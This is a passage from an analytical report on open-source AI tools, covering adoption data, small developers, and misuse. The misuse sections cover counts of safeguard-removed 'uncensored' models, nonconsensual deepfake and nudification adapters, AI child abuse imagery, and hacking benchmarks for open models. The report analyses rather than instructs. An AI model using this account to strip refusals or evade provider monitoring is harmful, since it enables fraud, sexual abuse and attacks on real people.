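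Their reverse calculation is closer to what users of open models gained. If open models had disappeared and their users had moved to the cheapest closed model of equal quality, total spending would have risen by only 1 to 3.5 per cent, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year across the market. The increase is small partly because few customers used open models and partly because some closed models, such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite series, were also cheap.

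Neither number measures how much of the money would go to small developers, because the data don't distinguish small users, such as students, from large ones, such as banks. Both also exclude fine-tuned models and models that people run on their own machines.

### Open models' share in 2026

The 20 per cent share is out of date. NeuronFeed, summarising Mozilla's research, reports that open-weight models handled about a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025 and a majority by summer 2026, when they held the top seven places. The investor Tunguz put their share at 69.1 per cent, counting only tokens from models that could be classed as open or closed.

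The same thing happened at Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications and runs a service for developers similar to OpenRouter. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that open-weight models processed 56 per cent of the service's tokens in August. The average price per token fell by 23 per cent that month.

This suggests that some of the reluctance Nagle and Yue found was temporary. Customers switched in large numbers once the models improved and switching became familiar. But token counts are a poor measure of how many customers switched, since one company running coding agents all day can use more tokens than thousands of hobbyists. Tunguz also found that usage jumps after each launch, when developers test new models on a large scale.

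How spending has changed is less clear. In July 2026 Mozilla reported that open models had about a third of usage and 4 per cent of revenue. Nagle and Yue found the same revenue share for summer 2025, so Mozilla's figure may describe an older market. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) calls all the available measurements of adoption "incredibly imprecise" and relies mainly on the fortunes of three start-ups that host open models.

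Many of the leading open models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed, and American companies publish open ones as well. The share of usage that goes to Chinese models is therefore not a measure of the share that goes to open ones, though news reports sometimes treat the two as the same. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week to 22 November, or 53 per cent.

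### Independent developers on Hugging Face

Small developers also publish models, and here the evidence covers a longer period. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, obtained Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted each user at most once a day per model and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. For a sample of the most downloaded models, they worked out what kind of publisher each one came from:

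| Publisher | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 9.2% |
| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.8% | 9.6% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 6.4% | 5.4% |

Unaffiliated users' share rose from 17 to 39 per cent. Most of the increase came in a single step after the release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, although people often describe it as steady, and the share has hardly changed since 2024. Thousands of people made adapters that taught the image generator a new artistic style, which LoRA let them do with little computing power.

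The 39 per cent is a share of downloads and doesn't show how many independent developers there are. A few very popular developers account for a lot of it. Over the whole period, one user called Bingsu received 5.3 per cent of downloads, compared with Google's 6.5 per cent. Most of Bingsu's downloads were of a set of small models that find faces in generated images so that another program can touch them up.

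Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, points out that the public count includes automated requests and repeat visits. When programmers change a piece of software, a server often reinstalls everything and runs tests, and each run can add a download. For example, vLLM's tests download a small, outdated Meta model that hardly anyone still uses.

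The public counts can therefore become implausibly large. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model of the kind the clinic's developers used to search their documents, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*. That is 70 per cent of the total that Longpre and colleagues counted for all models over five years, after removing repeat downloads.

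Download counts can also understate use. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, point out that a company can download a model once, store it and serve it to any number of customers. They track about 1,500 language models and still find that downloads follow roughly the same trends as other measures of use. Longpre and colleagues likewise recommend their data for broad trends and relative popularity. The shift from companies to individuals is large enough that it would still appear even if the counts were off by a good deal.

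### Why people run models themselves

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) looked for users' reasons on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own hardware. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written between March 2023 and January 2025. A program grouped the posts into 56 topics, and the researchers chose 23 relevant to their questions. From these they took the posts with the most comments, removed those about closed models or particular hardware, and analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments in detail. One researcher labelled the themes and discussed them regularly with the others.

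A study like this can show what reasons people have and how they explain them, but not how common each reason is. People who have given up on local models don't post much on a forum for enthusiasts, and popular threads favour topics that people like to argue about.

Many members wanted control over the system they depended on. One complained that a provider had changed its model without notice and broken a working process. Another got very different answers when sending the same prompt to the same service. A downloaded model doesn't change unless its user changes it. Governments can also interrupt a hosted service. Fortune (2026) mentions a brief ban on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026.

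Privacy was another reason. One member used a language model in therapy and needed to keep patients' words on a local machine. Others didn't want to send their code or personal data to an American company. Some members disliked the content filters on commercial models and wanted to write horror or erotic fiction without refusals.

Members also valued being able to experiment without worrying about usage charges. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest commercial provider. The $20 excludes the price of the computer. If it was like the $3,000 workstation in the previous section, the owner would need eight jobs of this size to recover its price. The clinic would take more than two centuries to process that many tokens. Another member calculated that, at OpenAI's prices, an Apple computer would have to run at full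 capacity for six years to pay for itself. Local hardware saves money for people who have large batches of work that can run overnight, or who already own a good graphics card for games.

The most common practical complaint was that the software was hard to use. Members described a steep learning curve, long installation instructions, and components scattered across many GitHub projects. One asked why running a language model should be any harder than running Firefox. New versions of a runtime sometimes couldn't open older model files, so members had to repair systems that had worked the day before.

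Some members were also disappointed with the models themselves, which they found weaker than closed ones in general ability and in languages other than English. The posts end in January 2025, and open models have improved a lot since then. In its September 2026 edition, Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months in the length of task they can complete. The gap is larger in some kinds of agent work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests long tasks at a computer's command line, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 per cent and the best open model scored 67.9 per cent, according to Carey in *Mozilla Report*.

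### A radio station, a cassava field and a start-up

Some small organisations use open-source tools to build something that no company sells. In the far north of New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media has built speech recognition for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It trained its models on community recordings using NeMo, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia. Mozilla notes that the recordings' licence keeps them with the communities that provided them.

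Farmers in East Africa can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis of the plant's disease from an app that researchers at the PlantVillage project built with TensorFlow. The model is small enough to run on the phone, so the app works without a signal. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, presents this project and the broadcaster's as successes but gives no figures for how much time the broadcaster saves or how much of their crop the farmers save.

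Thinking Machines is a start-up with far more money than most. Its fine-tuning service, Tinker, offers only open-weight models from other developers, according to Hugging Face. A company needs the owners' permission to build such a service on closed models, so the free weights made Tinker possible.

### Computing power and dependence on large firms

Free software doesn't give small developers the computing power that large models need. A member of r/LocalLLaMA remarked that nobody could build a good model in a garage or a small university laboratory any more. Longpre and colleagues also found a widening gap among users. The mean size of downloaded models grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A minority of users had moved to very large models, while the typical download was still small enough to run on a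 phone.

Usage is also extremely concentrated. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports, from the hub's own summer figures, that 1.5 per cent of repositories accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads. More than 85 per cent of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. On these figures, a developer who uploads a model can expect few people to download it.

A model with few downloads can still be useful. An adapter for one clinic's letters, for example, needs only one. And 1.5 per cent of 2.96 million repositories is still about 44,000, far more than the large laboratories have published. The exact percentages deserve some caution. They imply that about 426,000 models had reached 200 downloads, half as many as Longpre and colleagues counted a year earlier, so the two analyses must have counted differently.

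Defenders of open-source AI reply that small teams can compete by adapting large models instead of training them, and there is good evidence for this. By the summer of 2026, Hugging Face hosted 28,531 copies of Qwen models in llama.cpp's GGUF format, and Alibaba had made only 54 of them. Hugging Face also found that individual users were the fourth most common source of new models on its trending list.

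Lee and colleagues describe a forum member who published WizardVicunaLM, a model fine-tuned with a new method, but couldn't afford to train larger versions. Other members donated computing power and produced models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, then compressed them to run on ordinary machines. Another member, tired of updates that broke things, made a more stable version of llama.cpp called KoboldCpp. Some members earned money by fine-tuning models or installing them for businesses, though Lee and colleagues don't report how much.

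Adapting models is a business opportunity for small developers, but it leaves them dependent on whoever supplies the original. In February 2026, 69 per cent of new fine-tuned language models and adapters were based on Qwen, according to Lambert and Brand. Eighteen months earlier, Meta's Llama had led with 44 per cent, but by February its share had fallen to 11 per cent. Developers can evidently change suppliers, but they have to fine-tune and test again each time, and most end up with the same new supplier.

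If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen's weights, everyone could keep using the Apache-licensed models they already had, which is more protection than customers of a closed service get. But those models would soon fall behind, and no small team could train the next one. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* raises a related problem: when a laboratory withholds its data and code, its design choices become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model. For example, if Qwen handles Swahili badly, thousands of models derived from it will too, unless somebody collects the data to improve it.

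Developers can also become dependent on particular hardware and software. theCUBE Research argues that a company using open weights may still be tied to one maker's chips or one runtime. AMD and Nvidia published more new models on Hugging Face in 2026 than any other organisation, partly to show what their chips can do. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face.

### Which gains come from the tools

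Prices on OpenRouter are low mainly because hosting companies can offer free models such as DeepSeek-V3 without paying to develop them. Open tools also lower prices, since many of these companies run vLLM or software based on it. Without such tools, they would have to write their own, as the large closed laboratories do, which would cost more, and some would never have entered the market.

For people who run models themselves, the value of a downloadable model is hard to separate from the value of the program that runs it. The therapist who uses a local computer to keep patients' words private needs both, so adding the two values together would count the same benefit twice.

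The clearest gains from tools alone go to people who train models on their own data, like the Māori broadcaster, and to developers who build on closed models. A two-person company can use LangChain to connect GPT-6.2 to its customer database without downloading any weights. Studies of open models don't count this benefit. On OpenRouter, that company appears as a customer of OpenAI.

Large companies get the same software as small developers, at the same price. More than 30 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts on Hugging Face. A small team can now build in a week what once took a department, but its competitors can too. The team's advantage is most likely to last where it has something its competitors lack, such as recordings of te reo Māori or the trust of a clinic.

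## How do the same tools make harmful systems easier to deploy?

The free software that lets a two-person company compete with a large one is also free to fraudsters. llama.cpp runs a model that writes scam messages the same way it runs a clinic's AI assistant, and the volunteers who maintain it can't see which one someone is running.

### What a harmful project needs

Anyone deploying a harmful AI system needs much the same things as the clinic's developers did: a model, the skill to adapt it, hardware to run it on, an interface, and a way to spread the result. Honest developers have spent years making all of these easier to get.

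Model hubs supply the model, adapters and quantization reduce the computing resources needed to alter and run it, and runtimes and agent frameworks turn it into a working program. A developer can then publish the finished program on GitHub, where strangers can install it by following a page of instructions.

Once a specialist has adapted a model and uploaded it, most people who download the file can use it without learning how to adapt one themselves. The clinic's developers relied on this when they downloaded a volunteer's quantized copy of Granite instead of making their own. For the same reason, the number of people who could build a harmful model is a poor guide to the number who could use one.

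People who run a model on their own computer also avoid the accounts, logs, filters and bans that a company can use to supervise a hosted model. This is a side effect of the privacy that the clinic wanted for its patients' documents.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each of the five requirements stops half of the people who would like to build a harmful system, so that one in 32 gets through. If free tools remove two of the requirements, one in eight gets through, which is four times as many. The real increase would probably be smaller, because the requirements tend to stop the same people. For example, someone who can't adapt a model often can't set up a server either. The tools also don't help with the parts of a crime that don't involve software, such as collecting money from fraud victims. If that was always the hard part, a better chatbot won't lead to many more frauds.

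### Text models that no longer refuse

Most developers of open-weight language models train them to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can alter them until the model complies. The most detailed count of models altered in this way is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by Garcia, May and colleagues at 10a Labs, an AI security company. They searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This gave them 17,727 repositories dating from January 2024 to early March 2026, which OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted into five groups:

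| GPT-5's classification | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original safeguard-removed model | 3,471 |
| Compressed copy of one | 8,164 |
| Merge with another model | 547 |
| Malicious dataset | 178 |
| False positive | 5,367 |

At least 1,055 accounts published models with their safeguards removed, and 61 per cent of them published only one. A similar number of accounts made compressed copies of these models to fit on a home computer, but three of them made 52 per cent of the copies. The busiest made 2,905 and takes requests from the public. Only 24 per cent of the accounts that removed safeguards also made compressed copies, so most leave that step to others. Garcia and colleagues saw no sign that the two groups coordinate.

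Each original had 2.4 compressed copies on average. Volunteers make such copies of nearly every popular model, including IBM's Granite, so the copies don't by themselves show a deliberate effort to keep the studied models in circulation. The third-busiest account in the study belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, including 364 with their safeguards removed.

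The study's figures for how much each account specialises are doubtful. Garcia and colleagues report that models with their safeguards removed make up 80 per cent of the busiest account's output and 6 per cent of the student's, but 364 out of 26,000 is only 1.4 per cent. They may have calculated these percentages from their search results instead of from everything the accounts had published. If so, the busiest account is probably less specialised than it appears.

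Models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary gaming graphics card, made up 41 per cent of the entries. The 12,360 relevant repositories make up about 0.6 per cent of the roughly two million models that Hugging Face reported for 2025. This small share is not very reassuring, because someone with bad intentions needs only one working model.

Not all models with their safeguards removed work as labelled. Garcia and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sokhansanj, who found that such models complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests.

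### The applications people built on them

Garcia and colleagues also searched GitHub for software that uses these models. From 44,705 candidates, they kept 1,643 applications that included, recommended or defaulted to a model with its safeguards removed. They classed 411 (25 per cent) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous.

General chatbots made up 37 per cent of the applications. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16 per cent. The rest included 92 programs for sexual role-play or stories and nine that generate malware.

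One GitHub user had published two hacking tools that both ran on an existing model with its safeguards removed. Without training anything, this developer turned a general chatbot into a tool for attackers by adding instructions, connections to other software and an interface. Another 110 repositories mention a connection to the messaging service Telegram, which lets the developer offer the model as a bot. People can use such a bot without a graphics card and without installing a model, because the developer has already set it up.

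Companies also take part. One commercial AI service paid the creator of a well-known family of models with their safeguards removed to make another one, and it sells access to an uncensored model for $0.20 per million input tokens. Volunteers repackaged the commissioned model in 73 versions, and 77 GitHub projects use either the model or the company's service. One volunteer, bartowski, also made the quantized Granite that the clinic's developers downloaded.

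### Why the applications multiplied

In mid-2024, about 30 new applications of this kind appeared on GitHub each month. By late 2025, the number was between 140 and 188. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the supply of models jumped. Until October 2025, people published about 89 original safeguard-removed models a month. In November, a program that automated the removal of safeguards came into use, and the average rose to about 338 a month.

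Garcia and colleagues think Ollama explains the earlier rise. By mid-2025 it had become an easy way to install and run a model. The instructions for 43 per cent of the applications mention Ollama, while only 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Thirty per cent of the applications run on a single family of models with their safeguards removed, which anyone can install from Ollama's catalogue with one command. On this view, plenty of altered models already existed, and developers had been waiting for a convenient way to use them.

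The growth began before the November 2025 program, so the program can't have started it. The case for Ollama as a cause is weaker, because Garcia and colleagues don't measure how its use grew. Open models also improved a great deal in 2025, and coding agents began to write whole applications, which made software of every kind easier to publish.

The study can't show that misuse is growing faster than legitimate use, because it doesn't count the ordinary applications developers built on open models over the same months. If those also grew about fivefold, harmful projects on GitHub grew at about the same rate as legitimate ones.

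Some of its other numbers suggest general growth. The automated program produced about 55 per cent of the new originals in November and nearly the same share in early 2026. People made the other 150 or so a month in other ways, well above the earlier 89, though some of these may also have come from the program, because a fifth of all originals carry no sign of how they were altered. The choice of models also followed the wider market. Chinese models rose from 1 per cent of new safeguard-removed repositories in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. Most were versions of Qwen, which was becoming the usual starting point for every kind of fine-tuning.

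### How far to trust the 25 per cent

A keyword search finds people who advertise what they are doing, so it can pick up a teenager's weekend project named after a famous criminal chatbot and miss a gang that keeps its code private. GitHub also returns at most 1,000 results per search, which cut off some of the Chinese and Japanese results. The true number of applications could therefore be much higher than 1,643, and the typical one it found could be less harmful than those it missed.

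A language model classified the repositories in a single pass, and no person checked a sample of its decisions. The lack of checking matters more for the applications than for the models, because so few of the candidates were genuine applications. Garcia and colleagues discarded about 43,000 of the 44,705 GitHub repositories. If the classifier wrongly accepted just 1% of the unsuitable repositories, about 430 of the 1,643 applications, more than a quarter, would be mistakes.

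The count of models is better supported. Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed, and Lin and colleagues identified about 11,000 with a different method. Both figures are close enough to 12,360 to suggest that GPT-5 made no large error in the count.

The study's categories may make the applications look worse than they are. It classed every application as either malicious or ambiguous, with no group for harmless software. Yet a lawyer might want a document-processing program that doesn't refuse to summarise evidence from a murder trial, and people who test a company's security with its permission need a model that will discuss attacks. The malicious group covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that takes advantage of missing safeguards, which could include erotic fiction that is legal in most countries. If all 92 sexual role-play and story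 programs were in that group, the other 319 applications in it would make up 19 per cent of all the applications.

Few of the applications seem to have attracted many users. Together, the 1,643 applications received about 11,600 stars on GitHub, where people use stars to bookmark projects they like. That is an average of about seven each, but the 109 applications that ran on one producer's models received 4,264 of the stars, so the others averaged fewer than five. Some have probably never run anywhere except on their author's computer. Stars are only a rough measure of use, since criminals have little reason to bookmark their tools in public, but Garcia and colleagues offer no better one and identify no victims.

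### Adapters that depict real people

It is easier to see whom an image generator might hurt, because people often name an adapter after the person it depicts. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image generators and adapters. Almost all seemed intended for making photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. Users downloaded these models 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Four in five were tagged as using LoRA, the method that the clinic's developers could use to teach their assistant a house style.

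The hundred most popular of these models on Civitai included 97 of individual women and one of an individual man. Most of the people they depicted were actresses or musicians. But the top hundred received only 1.4 million downloads, less than a tenth of the total, so most of the demand was for thousands of less popular models. Not everyone depicted was famous. More than 1,100 models had tags referring to Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

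Hawkins and colleagues then looked more closely at 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face that belonged to two families of image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux. About 2,080 of them depicted real people, and 96 per cent of those people were women. None of the pages indicated that the person had agreed. All but about 200 of these models were on Civitai.

The researchers didn't train an adapter themselves to measure the effort. Uploaders described using as few as 20 pictures of a person, and a tutorial advertised training times of about 15 minutes. It called for a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, the same amount as the card in the clinic's desktop computer. Even if these claims are optimistic by a factor of ten, someone with a good gaming PC could make an adapter in an afternoon, and someone who downloads a finished one can skip the training.

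A small number of accounts uploaded many of the celebrity models. The models came from 2,804 accounts, of which one uploaded 975 and about half uploaded just one. Money doesn't seem to have been the main motive, at least on the site itself, where tips for all these models came to about $1,500.

Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, which makes better pictures than earlier open models and is cheaper to adapt. By December people were uploading almost 2,400 celebrity models a month, and 44 per cent of the new Flux adapters that month depicted real people. LoRA and the websites already existed, so the better base model seems to have caused the jump. In the study of text models, an easier runtime seems to have had a similar effect. Both explanations rest mainly on timing.

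It is harder to say how many of the downloads led to sexual images. Uploaders had tagged 14.5 per cent of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2 per cent "nude". Civitai didn't allow sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a good reason not to advertise that purpose. Some still mentioned in their descriptions that they had trained an adapter on sexual pictures. Hawkins and colleagues decided for ethical reasons not to generate any images, so they couldn't test what the models produce. Nobody knows how many pictures came from the 14.9 million downloads, because a person might never use a downloaded adapter or might make thousands of pictures with it.

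### Nudification tools on Hugging Face

Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai later banned AI models of real people. Users then re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

A year later the hub still hosted such tools. In June 2026 Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one user who offered more than a dozen adapters for making fake nude pictures of people in and around politics. The targets included sitting members of Congress from both parties, a senior judge and several well-known commentators. Many were women close to the Republican Party.

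The evidence of sexual intent is much stronger for these adapters than for most models on Civitai. Their filenames showed that they were meant to run on an image generator used mainly for pornography. None of the files had an age check. Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without the consent of the people it shows, and the company didn't answer Transformer's questions before publication. Transformer named only one of the sitting politicians, a congresswoman who had already spoken publicly about seeing deepfake pornography of herself. It presented no evidence that anyone had made pictures with these adapters.

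Hugging Face also lets people use models without downloading them, through demonstration apps called Spaces. These run in a web browser, so users don't need to install software or have the hardware to run the model themselves. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces by asking each to undress the woman in a picture, which was AI-generated to avoid harming anyone. Seven complied with a simple request. Only 3 per cent of the Spaces audited for the report showed any sign of checking the pictures they produced.

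The investigators also set up their own Space to see what people would ask for. Of the requests they monitored, 73 per cent were sexual. Of these, 83 per cent were for images that undressed or otherwise sexualised a person, about three in five of all requests. Women were the targets in 95 per cent of cases and minors in 6.7 per cent. This is better evidence of intent than a download count, because each user asked for a particular picture.

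A Space runs on a company's computers, so the company could check how it is used, whereas nobody can check a runtime on a private PC. The people who run the Spaces and the hub have therefore chosen not to make these checks. In a letter dated two days after AI Forensics published its findings, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked Hugging Face what it would do about sexual deepfakes (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). The letter relied on reporting by *WIRED* that people had used tools on Hugging Face to make sexual content depicting women and children.

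*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the anonymous forum 4chan, found that nudification, once aimed mainly at famous people, had spread to everyday people through open-source tools and users who make pictures for one another. Someone who can't run the software can ask a stranger on the forum to do it.

### Abuse images of children

The most serious evidence concerns child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity legally permitted to view this material, finds it online and works to have websites remove it. In 2025, its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of child sexual abuse, according to the charity's *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The analysts placed 65 per cent of these videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of criminal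 videos made without AI.

*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the foundation found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98 per cent of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender. Most of the children appeared to be between seven and 13, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (bdnews24, 2026).

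The number of still images in six months of 2026 exceeded that for all of 2025 partly because the number had dropped in 2025. The foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) puts the 2025 total for images and videos 14 per cent above that for 2024, which implies about 7,040 items in 2024, nearly all of them still images. The number of images therefore fell by more than a third in 2025, while the number of videos rose sharply. The 2026 figure is still alarming because at that rate the year would end with about 12,600 images, some 80 per cent more than in 2024.

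The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that these totals also vary with where analysts look and what the public reports to them. Offenders sometimes make large sets of pictures of the same child, so the number of images isn't the number of children. The foundation can't see what people keep on their own computers or share through encrypted networks, so the real amount is certainly higher than the count.

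The foundation calls open-source systems, by which it means both software and open-weight models, offenders' "tool of choice". Offenders can run them privately, train them further on abuse images and use them without content filters. The foundation's analysts have seen forum members warn one another against cloud services for fear of being identified, and some forums ban people who use them. This is unusually direct evidence that monitoring by providers deters offenders and that open tools let them avoid it. But members of these forums care a great deal about anonymity, so the evidence may not apply to people who use commercial nudification apps. The foundation doesn't publish the share of images made with open tools.

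In December 2025, analysts found 202 models available for download on one forum. Some reproduced the faces of child actors, influencers and known abuse victims. As with text models, a few people do the technical work and many others use the results. Some discussions where members share models have had tens of thousands of views. The foundation also notes that many new open video models came out in 2025, when its count of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. An increase that large would have required better video models, but closed video generators also improved that year.

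### Where there are known victims

Some of the foundation's files link an open tool to a real person. Its analysts call one victim Olivia. A man she trusted abused her between the ages of three and eight, and his pictures of her have circulated ever since. Offenders have trained adapters on those pictures and offer the adapters as free downloads. Olivia is now in her twenties, and people can still use these tools to make new images of her as a child.

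In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, nearly 70 per cent of survivors whose abuse had been photographed or filmed constantly feared that someone would recognise them from the images, and 30 per cent said someone had. The survey predates AI-generated images, but an adapter that generates new images of a survivor adds to the pictures in which someone might recognise them.

In many other cases, the victims are known but the software isn't. British children made 420 reports of suspected fake sexual images of themselves in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. According to ESCB, the children's safeguarding board for Essex, the helpline had acted on 268 reports that involved suspected fakes and confirmed abuse material by the end of June. Some of the fakes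 may have been made with ordinary photo editing. In Spain in 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of nudification apps, and investigators identified 11 boys who had made or shared the pictures. Such apps may well run on open image generators, but the Internet Watch Foundation, which describes the case, doesn't establish that these did.

For the adapters on Civitai and Hugging Face, researchers know the tool and the person it depicts but haven't traced any pictures to a particular file. It would be surprising if 14.9 million downloads had produced no pictures, and an adapter made for fake nudes of a named woman may distress her even if nobody uses it. Still, the download counts measure how easily people can get these adapters rather than how often they use them to harm someone.

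For text models, researchers have so far counted models and applications but have not linked them to anyone who was harmed. The closest case is a set of chatbots the foundation found on the open web that act out child sexual abuse with users. Analysts also found illegal images on these services, but the foundation doesn't identify the models behind them.

This difference is partly because fake pictures leave more evidence than scam messages do. A fake picture shows its victim's face, and the file sometimes contains a record of the model and adapter that produced it. Someone who lost money to a scam can show the message to the police, but the police can't tell from the text alone whether a model wrote it, or which one.

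## What part do open tools play in cyberattacks?

In hacking cases, investigators have linked an open tool to its victims. In 2026, attackers used ARTEX, a free agent framework for breaking into computer networks, to steal the personal information of some 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The figure comes from an FBI alert of 13 November, which Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces.

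ARTEX contains no model. It works with Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models and with models that anyone can download. An attack that uses ARTEX is therefore evidence about open-source software, but not necessarily about open-weight models. Most of the published tests, however, are of models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading open-weight models with earlier closed ones.

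In one set of tests, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. It rated 18 of the tasks as suitable for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind. In AISI's earlier tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

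AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and ended about level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and wasn't among the best at hacking even when it was new.

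A well-run company would be a harder target than the simulated network, which had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI gives this test less weight than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so they may be slightly stronger than these results suggest.

The open models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens through the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but on short tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

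*Open-weight models*, published in October by the research group Epoch AI, puts open models further behind in hacking ability, at six to seven months. That estimate is based on how GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, scored on a combined index of hacking ability. The choice of test probably explains some of the difference, since AISI's two tests gave gaps of four months and almost seven for a single model.

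The timing of releases may explain the rest. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had measured. An open model that matches the closed models of February but not those of April is four months behind if it comes out in June, and six months behind if it comes out in August. The gap grows until an open model reaches April's level, then shrinks suddenly. Open models were closer on general ability, where Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

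Measuring the gap in months also obscures how far apart the models' abilities can be. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed with AISI that GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6. But in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 earned 21 per cent of the available points on ExploitBench, which tests models on building attacks on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Opus 4.8 earned 38 per cent and Mythos Preview 57 per cent. These scores make the argument in Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) look premature. Uren had claimed that it no longer made much difference who was allowed to use Anthropic's Mythos, because free models were catching up.

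However, CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, and Anthropic reserves the most capable version for organisations that register. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can use its full capabilities. For an attacker without approved access, the practical difference between GLM-5.2 and the closed models is therefore smaller than the difference in their scores.

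### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners could try it in controlled environments while the company tested and strengthened its safeguards. According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, these safeguards included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training goes with the weights when someone downloads them, and Z.ai acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control what people did with the model after that.

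Z.ai published its own test results, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, sets beside those of other models:

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | not given | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | not given | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 (open) | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (closed) | 83.8% | 78.0% |

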